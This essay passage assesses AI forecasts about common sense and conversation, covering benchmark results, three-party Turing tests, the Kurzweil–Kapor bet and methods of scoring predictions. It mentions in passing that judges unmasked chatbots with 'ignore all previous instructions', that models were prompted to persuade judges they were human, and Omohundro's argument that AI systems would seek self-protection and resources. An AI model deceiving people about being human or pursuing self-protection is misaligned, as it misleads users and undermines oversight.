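The models usually have the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,145 questions. Each includes numbers that prompt a calculation but proposes a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan.

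Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 percent, about ten and four points above their respective predecessors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched people on the paired questions, scored only 14.4 percent. Sometimes the models identified the problem but went ahead with the task anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so in 86 percent of the cases where it had identified the problem. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it.

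These scores don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes in normal use. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their questions, kept the versions that a strong model got wrong, and say the set is designed to expose weaknesses. A person might also do the sum in a question like this to be helpful, so a strict reading of the scores requires a human score on the same items for comparison.

An optimist who shares Hinton's view can interpret the results to mean that the models have learned the facts from data but fail because something else in the question distracts them, as also happens to people in a hurry. If better prompts can fix many of the errors, more training may fix them too.

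Marcus and Davis can reply that common sense means applying a fact without being reminded of it. McCarthy's 1959 definition supports them because it requires a program to deduce consequences "automatically". The car wash question also fits their prediction that new errors would keep replacing old ones, since systems far more capable than GPT-3 got it wrong.

The evidence for LeCun's view is mixed. Most models did worst on questions about where objects have to be, as one would expect if models learn physical facts poorly from text. But a model that can state the relevant fact when asked directly has learned it, so gaps in the training text can't fully explain the errors.

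On the lenient reading, the leading systems of 2026 have common sense, and a few probably had it by early 2025. On the strict reading, their common sense is still unproven. The best models make about as many errors as people on some tests, but they have shown a clear weakness on everyday questions with hidden conditions. That weakness may have shrunk, because the newest models in the studies of such questions, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were no longer the strongest by autumn 2026.

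### A test that both sides could accept

Li and colleagues came closest to a test that could settle the matter. They fixed their rules for choosing questions before they queried any model, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch so that any later change could be detected. To settle the question under the lenient reading, someone would only need to apply the same method to a random sample of everyday questions that people actually ask, and agree beforehand on a pass mark, such as 90 percent.

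The strict reading requires many more questions and a group of adults who had no part in choosing them. If adults get 3 percent wrong and a model gets 5 percent wrong, a study would need roughly 1,500 independent answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The strangeness of a model's errors needs to be measured separately. The organisers could mix the model's wrong answers with people's, rewrite them all in the same style, and ask judges which ones came from a machine. If the judges did no better than chance, the model's errors would be no stranger than a person's. This works only if answers are free-form, because an answer picked from a list, such as "walk", looks the same whoever picked it. Kocijan and colleagues reviewed 104 common-sense benchmarks and found only one that allowed free-form answers.

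## Whether current systems can hold a conversation

A forecast that machines will "hold a conversation" could mean that they will give fluent replies, stay coherent through a long exchange or pass for a person. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, hardly anyone has disputed that machines can give fluent replies. Whether they can do the other two depends on how long the conversation lasts and who judges it. Two well-known forecasts specified some of their terms.

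### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000. The money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor wrote that the computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He thought it would fail because it couldn't understand the subtler parts of human experience and emotion. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, and thought detailed brain scans would show programmers how to reproduce the brain's abilities. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he described Kapor's points as the classic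 arguments against such machines.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules for a trial:

1. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is a computer and the other three are people the judges don't know.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges.
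3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking rule is strict enough that a computer would often fail even if the judges couldn't tell it from the humans. If they ranked the candidates at random and called the lowest one the machine, the computer would pass a trial only about 56 percent of the time. A full session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set the number the computer must pass. In a session of three, this computer would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one trial and an 18 percent chance of passing them all.

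A three-person committee, with one member from each side and one from the middle ground, has to settle such details. It also picks the judges, who could be people who study chatbots for a living or people who have barely used one. The candidates may invent their life histories, so the computer can play a character.

The committee can hold sessions early if somebody pays for them, and the last session is due in 2029. The bet was still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020), in *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. The site also asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and the median answer was May 2029. That implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass by the end of 2029, so the forecasters apparently considered the bet's version easier.

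### Brooks's agent with a long memory

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He therefore published a table of forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) on 1 January 2018, and he has reviewed them every year since. One entry is a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He expected a short gap because smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo were already in people's homes.

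In January 2024 Brooks wrote that half of this had happened. ChatGPT could now listen and speak, and it didn't fall into recognisable patterns. But he said it had no memory it could update, apart from the recent text the model processes before producing each word. Two years later he said, "I was too optimistic." He thought language models would need some form of episodic memory, which stores particular past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

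Brooks was arguably too hard on himself. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that "no earlier than" means only that something won't happen before the stated year. Nobody demonstrated such an agent before 2023, so his "no earlier than" prediction was right. His date for deployed systems has no such label, and seems to be the year he expected them.

By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, because OpenAI had added software that saves information from them and includes it in the model's input. The model itself learns nothing from this, so Brooks can say that the problem remains. But his 2018 entry required only an agent that carries long-term context, without specifying how. His date was exactly right on a lenient reading. A stricter judge would also consider how much the agent remembers and how often it misremembers.

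### From Eugene Goostman to GPT-4.5

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The Daily Dot reported that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had fooled 33 percent of the judges in five-minute conversations, just over the 30 percent the organisers required. It also asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000.

Kurzweil didn't claim the money from his bet. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* recounts his objection that the bot's persona as a foreign teenager excused its mistakes. He had also predicted in a book that people would announce passes too early and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them. His objection is to his credit, since accepting the claim would have won him the bet 15 years early.

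The best evidence so far comes from three experiments in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, explain that this is harder for the machine than a one-on-one chat because the judge can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. Judges in earlier tests of this kind spotted older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

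The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each acted as the judge in four games and as the human candidate in four others. The games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. For a third experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes, which raised the median to 22 messages.

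The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the person. A judge guessing at random would do so half the time.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with a persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | – |
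| Llama 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the judges were paying attention. If the judges had guessed in every game, ELIZA would also have scored about 50 percent. Its low scores therefore make the high scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 much more convincing.

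These results easily beat Turing's 1950 forecast, which allowed judges to be right up to 70 percent of the time after five minutes. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 would still have met that standard with the Prolific judges, who correctly identified the person in 58 percent of its games, but would have narrowly missed it with the students, who were right in 72 percent.

### The persona

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without it were still told to convince the judge that they were human, and they still received the rules of the game and some recent news, but they did not pass among the students.

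Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and a language model without any would identify itself as an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine can pass. But part of the knowledge of how to seem human came from the researchers, who had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best, so the argument is weaker support for crediting that knowledge to the model.

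A machine can appear human more often than real people do because judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. A model playing a terse teenager may fit a judge's idea of a person better than a helpful stranger who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human candidates might have done as well if they had received the same instructions.

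Bergen therefore says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on whether people can detect deception by AI, similarly observes that language models routinely pass in casual settings but that few researchers treat this as evidence of intelligence. A forecaster could therefore be right that a machine would pass but wrong about what passing would prove.

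### What gave the machines away

Judges mostly made small talk, asking about daily life or personal details in 61 percent of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a trick that often works on chatbots, such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these methods work or whether skilled judges happened to choose them.

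Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against Kapor's view that the computer's lack of human experience would expose it. People have written a great deal about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and a model can learn from that writing what a person would say.

Kapor's argument may be stronger when the judges share an unusual experience. In an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Two hours would give a judge far more time to find such a gap than five or 15 minutes.

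When Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025, Marcus also objected, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, that a machine that fools many people some of the time might not fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machines. But that doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because people can use chatbots often without practising how to unmask them and learning from their mistakes. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges, practice with feedback, rewards for accuracy and tests of an hour or more.

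The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor allows the conditions that remain untested. GPT-5's 59 percent after 15 minutes is encouraging for Kurzweil, but each interview in the bet lasts two hours.

### Up to 100 minutes in Finnish

A test with no time limit took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They registered this prediction in advance. Each judge sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT, saw the two answers together, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions.

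Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. ChatGPT passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had set beforehand. Many judges mistook colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human author, but ChatGPT could write that way too. When judges relied on language, they were wrong considerably more often than right. They did better when they looked for the typical strengths and weaknesses of a language model.

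This experiment avoids one objection to the American ones, which is that the researchers wrote the model's persona. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the person's. So by 2026 a model could write instructions that made it seem human, at least in this format.

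The test was less demanding than its 30 to 100 minute games suggest, because the judges asked an average of about five questions each and had to answer another player's questions in the same period. The American judges exchanged more messages in 15 minutes. The sample was also small. Among the 33 judges who made up their minds, 52 percent were right, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 69 percent, so the result is compatible with judges who can spot the machine two times out of three. If a machine passes whenever a statistical test fails to show that judges did better than chance, a smaller experiment makes it easier to pass.

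In both countries, judges talked with one person and one machine at a time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes tests with several people and several AIs, on the grounds that the classic version covers only a small part of natural conversation.

### Keeping track over many turns

A machine can pass for a person in small talk and still be poor at long conversations, because small talk seldom depends on what someone said ten messages earlier, while practical conversations often do. For example, someone planning a holiday might ask for ideas, then mention that her father uses a wheelchair, and give her budget a few messages later. A good partner would take both details into account when suggesting holidays.

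In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. They split each request into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. The models did 39 percent worse on average than when they received the whole request at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message did little harm, so the split wording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

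The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, give a complete answer too early and keep it when new information contradicted it. Much of the decline was in reliability, with the same model solving a task on some attempts and failing it on others under these conditions. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fits these conversations better than it fits single long answers, since a model that went wrong early often failed to recover.

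A simulated user is less helpful than a real one, who would notice the misunderstanding and complain. The models also predate the leading systems of late 2026, which may cope better. Still, the experiment shows that fluent models that score well on single questions could be poor at waiting for the other person to finish explaining, a basic skill of conversation.

How well machines meet the standard of a coherent long exchange therefore depends on the purpose of the exchange. They can chat for 15 minutes without most people noticing anything wrong. The evidence from 2025 is much less favourable when the task changes during the conversation. Staying coherent over weeks or months depends on the kind of memory that Brooks was still waiting for in January 2026.

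### People who grow attached to chatbots

Hinton forecast that people would become attached to their machines. This can happen without people mistaking a machine for a human, and chatbot users usually know they are talking to a machine. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or 1.2 million people at around 800 million weekly users. OpenAI inferred this from their conversations, so it would have missed anyone who felt attached but didn't show it.

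Programs designed as companions probably provide better evidence. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025, as the ten years in Hinton's forecast were ending. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and that 52 percent used one regularly. These figures make it hard to deny that a sizeable number of people had grown attached to chatbots by 2025, although a teenager may use one regularly for fun or out of curiosity without being attached to it.

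Conversation was the easiest part of Hinton's forecast to fulfil. People were already attributing human qualities to ELIZA in the 1960s, although it could do little more than apply rules to what they typed.

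## How a loosely worded forecast is scored

Verdicts such as "right on a lenient reading" and "two years too late" are hard to compare, so a scorer has to turn them into numbers to compare Hinton's record with Marcus's. The arithmetic is easy, but the scorer must first decide what the forecaster claimed, how confidently, and whether it happened. Most of the disagreement is about those decisions.

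### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

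The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the natural logarithm of that probability with the minus sign removed, and lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
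| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100 percent instead, they can expect a worse score of 0.30.

### Hinton's decade as a number

Hinton gave no probability in 2015 when he forecast common sense "within a decade," so the scorer has to supply one. If the scorer reads the phrase as 90 percent, Hinton's Brier score is 0.01 under a lenient definition of common sense, which makes the forecast right, and 0.81 under a strict one, which makes it wrong. Hinton didn't define the term, and the scorer's choice of definition moves his score from near the best possible (0) to near the worst (1).

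A panel of judges could replace the single verdict. If 40 percent of them decided that machines had common sense by May 2025, Hinton's average score would be 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 from a constant 50 percent forecast. He would need 70 percent of the judges to agree with him just to match that 0.25. If 60 percent agreed, a majority vote would hide the disagreement and give him 0.01, while averaging the judges' verdicts would give him 0.33.

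The 90 percent is also a guess. If he meant 70 percent, his score would fall from 0.49 to 0.33 with the panel that was 40 percent in favour, but rise from 0.01 to 0.09 with a unanimous panel.

The score for conversation is 0.81 if "on the brink" meant within a year or two. It is 0.01 if the ten-year deadline applied, at least for judges who don't require the machine to keep track of a long and changing task.

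### What "never" costs

People who say that something will never happen would probably put its chance at no more than 1 percent. If it does happen, a 1 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98, only a little worse than the 0.81 of an optimist who gave a 90 percent chance to something that didn't happen. Its logarithmic score is 4.61, twice the optimist's 2.30. The Brier score can't go above 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecast of 0.1 percent would score 6.91, and a forecast of zero would score infinity, which no later success could offset.

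Scoring forecasts this way can produce odd rankings. Minsky's 1967 forecast and Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen" were both wrong. If we read them as probabilities of 90 percent and 1 percent, they score 2.30 and 4.61, which makes Bar-Hillel's much worse. But anyone deciding whether to pay for machine translation would have been better off listening to Bar-Hillel for half a century.

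One way to give him credit is to treat his forecast as a separate 1 percent forecast for each decade. From the 1960s to the 2010s he was right five times and wrong once. His average Brier score is then 0.16, clearly better than a constant forecast of 50 percent would get. On another standard rule, the logarithmic score, he averages 0.78, slightly worse than the constant forecast.

Shorter periods make his forecast look even better. With one question a year, his average logarithmic score falls to 0.09. But a 1 percent chance every year adds up to a 45 percent chance over sixty years, which is much higher than "no imaginable program" implies. The scorer should choose the period before calculating whom it favors.

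### Calibration needs many forecasts

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being well informed. For example, someone who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict how a toss will land.

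A handful of forecasts can't establish calibration. Suppose an expert makes five independent forecasts at 90 percent and all five come true. A well-calibrated expert would do this 59 percent of the time. An overconfident one, whose "90 percent" events happen only 70 percent of the time, would do it 17 percent of the time. With a hundred forecasts, the well-calibrated expert would get about 90 right and the overconfident one about 70, and their scores would rarely be close.

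Hinton's record contains far fewer than a hundred forecasts. Three of his dated forecasts are well known: that neural networks would take over translation within a few years, that radiologists would no longer be needed within five, and that machines would have common sense within ten. The first was right and the second was wrong. If all three were 90 percent forecasts, his average Brier score is 0.28 if a lenient reading of common sense makes the third right, and 0.54 if a strict reading makes it wrong. Both are worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 percent. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get at least one of three such forecasts wrong 27 percent of the time. The 2016 and 2022 surveys, with 32 milestones each, allow a better check than any one expert's remarks.

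### From a quotation to a score

A scorer who wants a result that both sides might accept could proceed like this:

1. Collect statements by a rule, such as every claim about language in a person's interviews over five years. People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, so a list made from memory will be unfair. A rule doesn't remove every bias. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the forecasts it graded for 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who publish forecasts about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it.
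2. Take the wording from the earliest source. Armstrong and colleagues recommend ignoring later clarifications, because people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe that they were right. For Hinton, this step also means separating his words from the reporter's.
3. Choose a reading and a probability before checking the outcome, and report how the score changes under other reasonable choices. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Someone who did count lines might have graded it differently.
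4. Use several judges and hide the forecaster's name from them. If that is impossible, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that judges imagine the Archbishop of Canterbury made the prediction and see whether their opinion changes.
5. Compare the score with that of a simple baseline, such as a constant 50 percent or what most forecasters expected at the time. Predicting something that everybody already expects takes no skill.
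6. List forecasts with open deadlines separately. LeCun's claim that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI by March 2027 has not come true yet, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has not failed yet. Counting the absence of a pass as a point against Kurzweil in 2026 would be premature.

Most real attempts skip at least one of these steps.

### Four kinds of prediction

Only some predictions about AI can be scored. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into dated forecasts, conditional forecasts, plans (claims that a particular approach would succeed if tried), and a mixed group of impossibility claims and general claims about the whole field.

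Armstrong and colleagues also sort predictions by the reasoning behind them. A forecaster may use a model of causes, extend a trend, compare the case with similar ones, argue philosophically, or rely on judgment. This sorting helps a reader decide how far to trust a prediction whose deadline has not passed. Armstrong and colleagues trust a well-supported trend more than an expert's hunch, which they trust more than a celebrity's.

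Their five case studies include the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's report. At the time, the proposal would have looked much more trustworthy than the report, so they conclude that it is very hard to tell in advance which predictor will be reliable.

John Searle's Chinese room is an awkward case because Searle accepted that a machine without understanding might behave perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from the intuitions behind his argument:

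- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbolic programs with understanding will not succeed.
- A project that builds a machine from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions on an ordinary computer, if everything else is equal.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two predictions they had extracted from Searle's work correct and the third too early to call. Language models running on ordinary chips have since passed short Turing tests, which counts against the third. But it would be unfair to count this as Searle's error, since he never made the prediction himself. Armstrong and colleagues admit that an author may reject the predictions they extract.

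The difference between "could" and "would" also matters in another case study, as it does in the newspaper versions of Hinton's forecast. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues find strong support for the weaker claim that such a system could behave this way, but think the claim that most would do so needs further assumptions. The weaker claim is more likely to be true because it rules out less.

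### The database of 257 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to collect AI forecasts systematically. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI as capable as a person. Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of the 95 a single median year.

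The predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions said AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were written, and forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern. The data did not support another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

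Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expert judgment suggests that people become good at tasks they repeat often, can break into parts and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades. Armstrong and colleagues add that hard work on a known problem is fairly predictable, while new ideas are not. If AI requires an insight comparable to proving a famous open mathematical conjecture, nobody can say much about when it will come.

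The comparison between experts and others is weaker than it looks because it measures how much the members of each group disagree, not how far their predictions were from the truth. Two groups could have the same spread even if only one was centred on the right decade. In 2012 the true date was still unknown, so the database could only show that the earliest predictions had failed.

The groups may not be independent either. In a LessWrong discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, one reader suggested that non-experts may take their dates from experts, which would make the groups look alike even if only the experts knew anything. Someone replied that predictors rarely quote each other. The reader answered that predictors can influence each other without citing each other, as election forecasters do when they read each other's blogs. Another participant remembered that many of the non-experts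 in the data had relied on what experts said. If that is right, the similarity between the groups is a poor reason to ignore experts.

Reducing every prediction to one year also throws away whatever the predictor said about uncertainty, so nobody can use the database to check calibration. The database covers predictions about human-level AI as a whole, so it can make a reader suspicious of anyone who says "twenty years", but it doesn't show how well people forecast common sense or conversation.

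### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil offers a better test because he made many specific predictions with a date. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, each of whom worked through the statements in a random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers returned 531 verdicts:

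| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

A second group of volunteers judged the forecasts more harshly, rating 57 percent false or weakly false. That exercise did not use a random order, and Armstrong and colleagues give it less weight.

Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Kurzweil had predicted, for instance, that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Whether 42 percent is impressive depends on how likely each statement seemed in 1999, which is hard to reconstruct once the outcome is known.

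Kurzweil does worse on a Brier score. Excluding verdicts of "impossible to classify", 48 percent were favourable. If he was 90 percent sure of every statement, his average score is about 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every statement a 50 percent chance. This means only that he was right far less often than his tone implied, and he may still have known much more than most people about where computers were going.

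The 42 percent covers every subject in the book, so it doesn't measure how well Kurzweil forecast language. Two of his language predictions were that people would produce most text by dictating to a computer and that translating telephones would be commonly used for many pairs of languages. Both technologies existed in some form by 2011, but most people were still typing, and few made calls through a translator. A generous judge might accept these as correct forecasts of what machines could do, but Kurzweil wrote about what people would be using.

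The book also contains conversations with Molly, a fictional woman of the future. Armstrong and colleagues took from these the prediction that people will perceive feelings in machines that aren't much like humans. They considered this a safe prediction because people have attributed feelings to trees, storms and early chatbots. AI companions have since become popular, which fits the prediction well.

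Kurzweil graded himself far more generously than the volunteers did. One review he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94 percent), and another found 127 of 147 (86 percent). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that readers should trust his main trend, the exponential growth of computing, more than his judgment, because he doesn't seem to learn much from his mistakes.

Forecasters are not always lenient when they score their own predictions. In 2023 Jessica Taylor was asked about a puzzle that language models had failed to solve, which was to write 20 words with exactly two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times in a row. She thought a model might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar and easy for people. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marked this prediction as false and wrote that she had underestimated language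 models' progress.

### Marcus's seven out of seven

Marcus made seven short predictions for 2024 and later said that all seven had come true. At his request, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, checked them. For each one, Habryka wrote down an opposite and asked which of the two fitted the year better. His total was 3.25 out of 7:

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's grade |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
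| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |

Habryka thought a grader could reasonably reach four, or five at a stretch. Only the forecast about hallucinations has much to do with common sense or conversation, and both men counted it as correct.

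Writing out a prediction's opposite is a good way to check whether the prediction rules anything out, but a vague prediction has several possible opposites. Habryka took the opposite of "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. He thought the second had plainly happened, since companies everywhere were trying to add AI to their products. Other readers replied that trying to add AI isn't the same as adopting it. Nobody could know after one year whether the adoption would last, so this forecast arguably belonged on the list of open forecasts.

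Marcus and Habryka disagreed more sharply about GPT-5. OpenAI released nothing under that name in 2024, and Marcus said he deserved credit for choosing such an explicit test when practically everybody expected the model soon. Habryka considered OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, a massive advance. OpenAI had announced o3 by December, though the public couldn't use it yet. If the company had called one of these models GPT-5, Marcus's test would have given the opposite result, even though the technology was the same.

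In January 2024, a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76 percent chance of arriving before 2025, according to a figure one reader found. GPT-5 did not arrive by then, so the market's Brier score was 0.58. Someone who had put the chance at 10 percent would have received a better score of 0.01. Habryka's score of zero for Marcus's whole prediction is defensible, but it doesn't show that Marcus did better than the market on the narrower question of when GPT-5 would arrive.

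The score for Marcus's forecast of "7 to 10" models at GPT-4's level depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Habryka counted more than 20, so the forecast was too low. Marcus replied that there were about two when he wrote it and that his number had surprised people. Another reader said people in Habryka's circles were already expecting dozens in 2023. Marcus could have avoided the problem by writing "at least seven".

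His forecast for 2025, about the tasks in his bet with Brundage, was much easier to score because it specified a list of tasks, a number and a deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* marked it correct and added that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

### Grading 2,218 claims with language models

In March 2026, davegoldblatt published a far larger grading of Marcus, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. The analysis used language models to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's blog posts and judge them against the evidence as of 2 March. Davegoldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that evidence could settle, and that Marcus's specific technical criticisms held up best.

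The author explained the method in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage. Claude judged all 2,218 of Marcus's claims. As a cross-check, ChatGPT compared 164 broader themes with documents published by AI companies. No person verified the verdicts. The models found that 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations were supported, and that 41 percent of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble were contradicted. The author said the evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which Marcus had made increasingly often.

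Grading everything Marcus wrote on his blog avoids the common fault of grading only the mistakes a critic picks out. It is also useful for seeing which subjects he returned to and when, but it has serious problems as a score for his forecasting.

Many of the claims aren't forecasts, so being right about them doesn't show that a person can predict anything. One that the models marked as supported was a complaint about an AI-generated picture, that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another was that current driver-assistance systems were nowhere close to handling the complexity of real roads. That claim is labeled "descriptive" in its record and has no deadline.

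The claims also repeat each other. If Marcus wrote 120 times that language models make things up, that is closer to one forecast than to 120, so the large total makes the results look more precise than they are. One reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true statement would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. This would test an argument more fairly but require much more judgment.

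The most basic weakness is that Claude's verdicts come without reasons or sources. When a reader asked why one claim counted as supported, the author agreed that there was no trail of evidence for individual claims and that the result was closer to a first draft than a final verdict. He also acknowledged that using language models to judge claims about language models is circular. The cross-check with ChatGPT helps only a little, because both models may make the same mistakes and the companies whose documents ChatGPT consulted have little reason to publish evidence for Marcus's criticisms.

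Other research gives reason for caution about the verdicts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models struggled, but did better when given selected evidence. The grading of Marcus lacked evidence of that kind.

Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims on a five-point scale from true to false. According to the paper's web page, at least one model disagreed with the others on 63 percent of the claims. Some of those ratings may have differed by only one step, and the lead author runs a fact-checking company that benefits if people distrust a single chatbot's answer. Still, a different model could well have given Marcus a different score.

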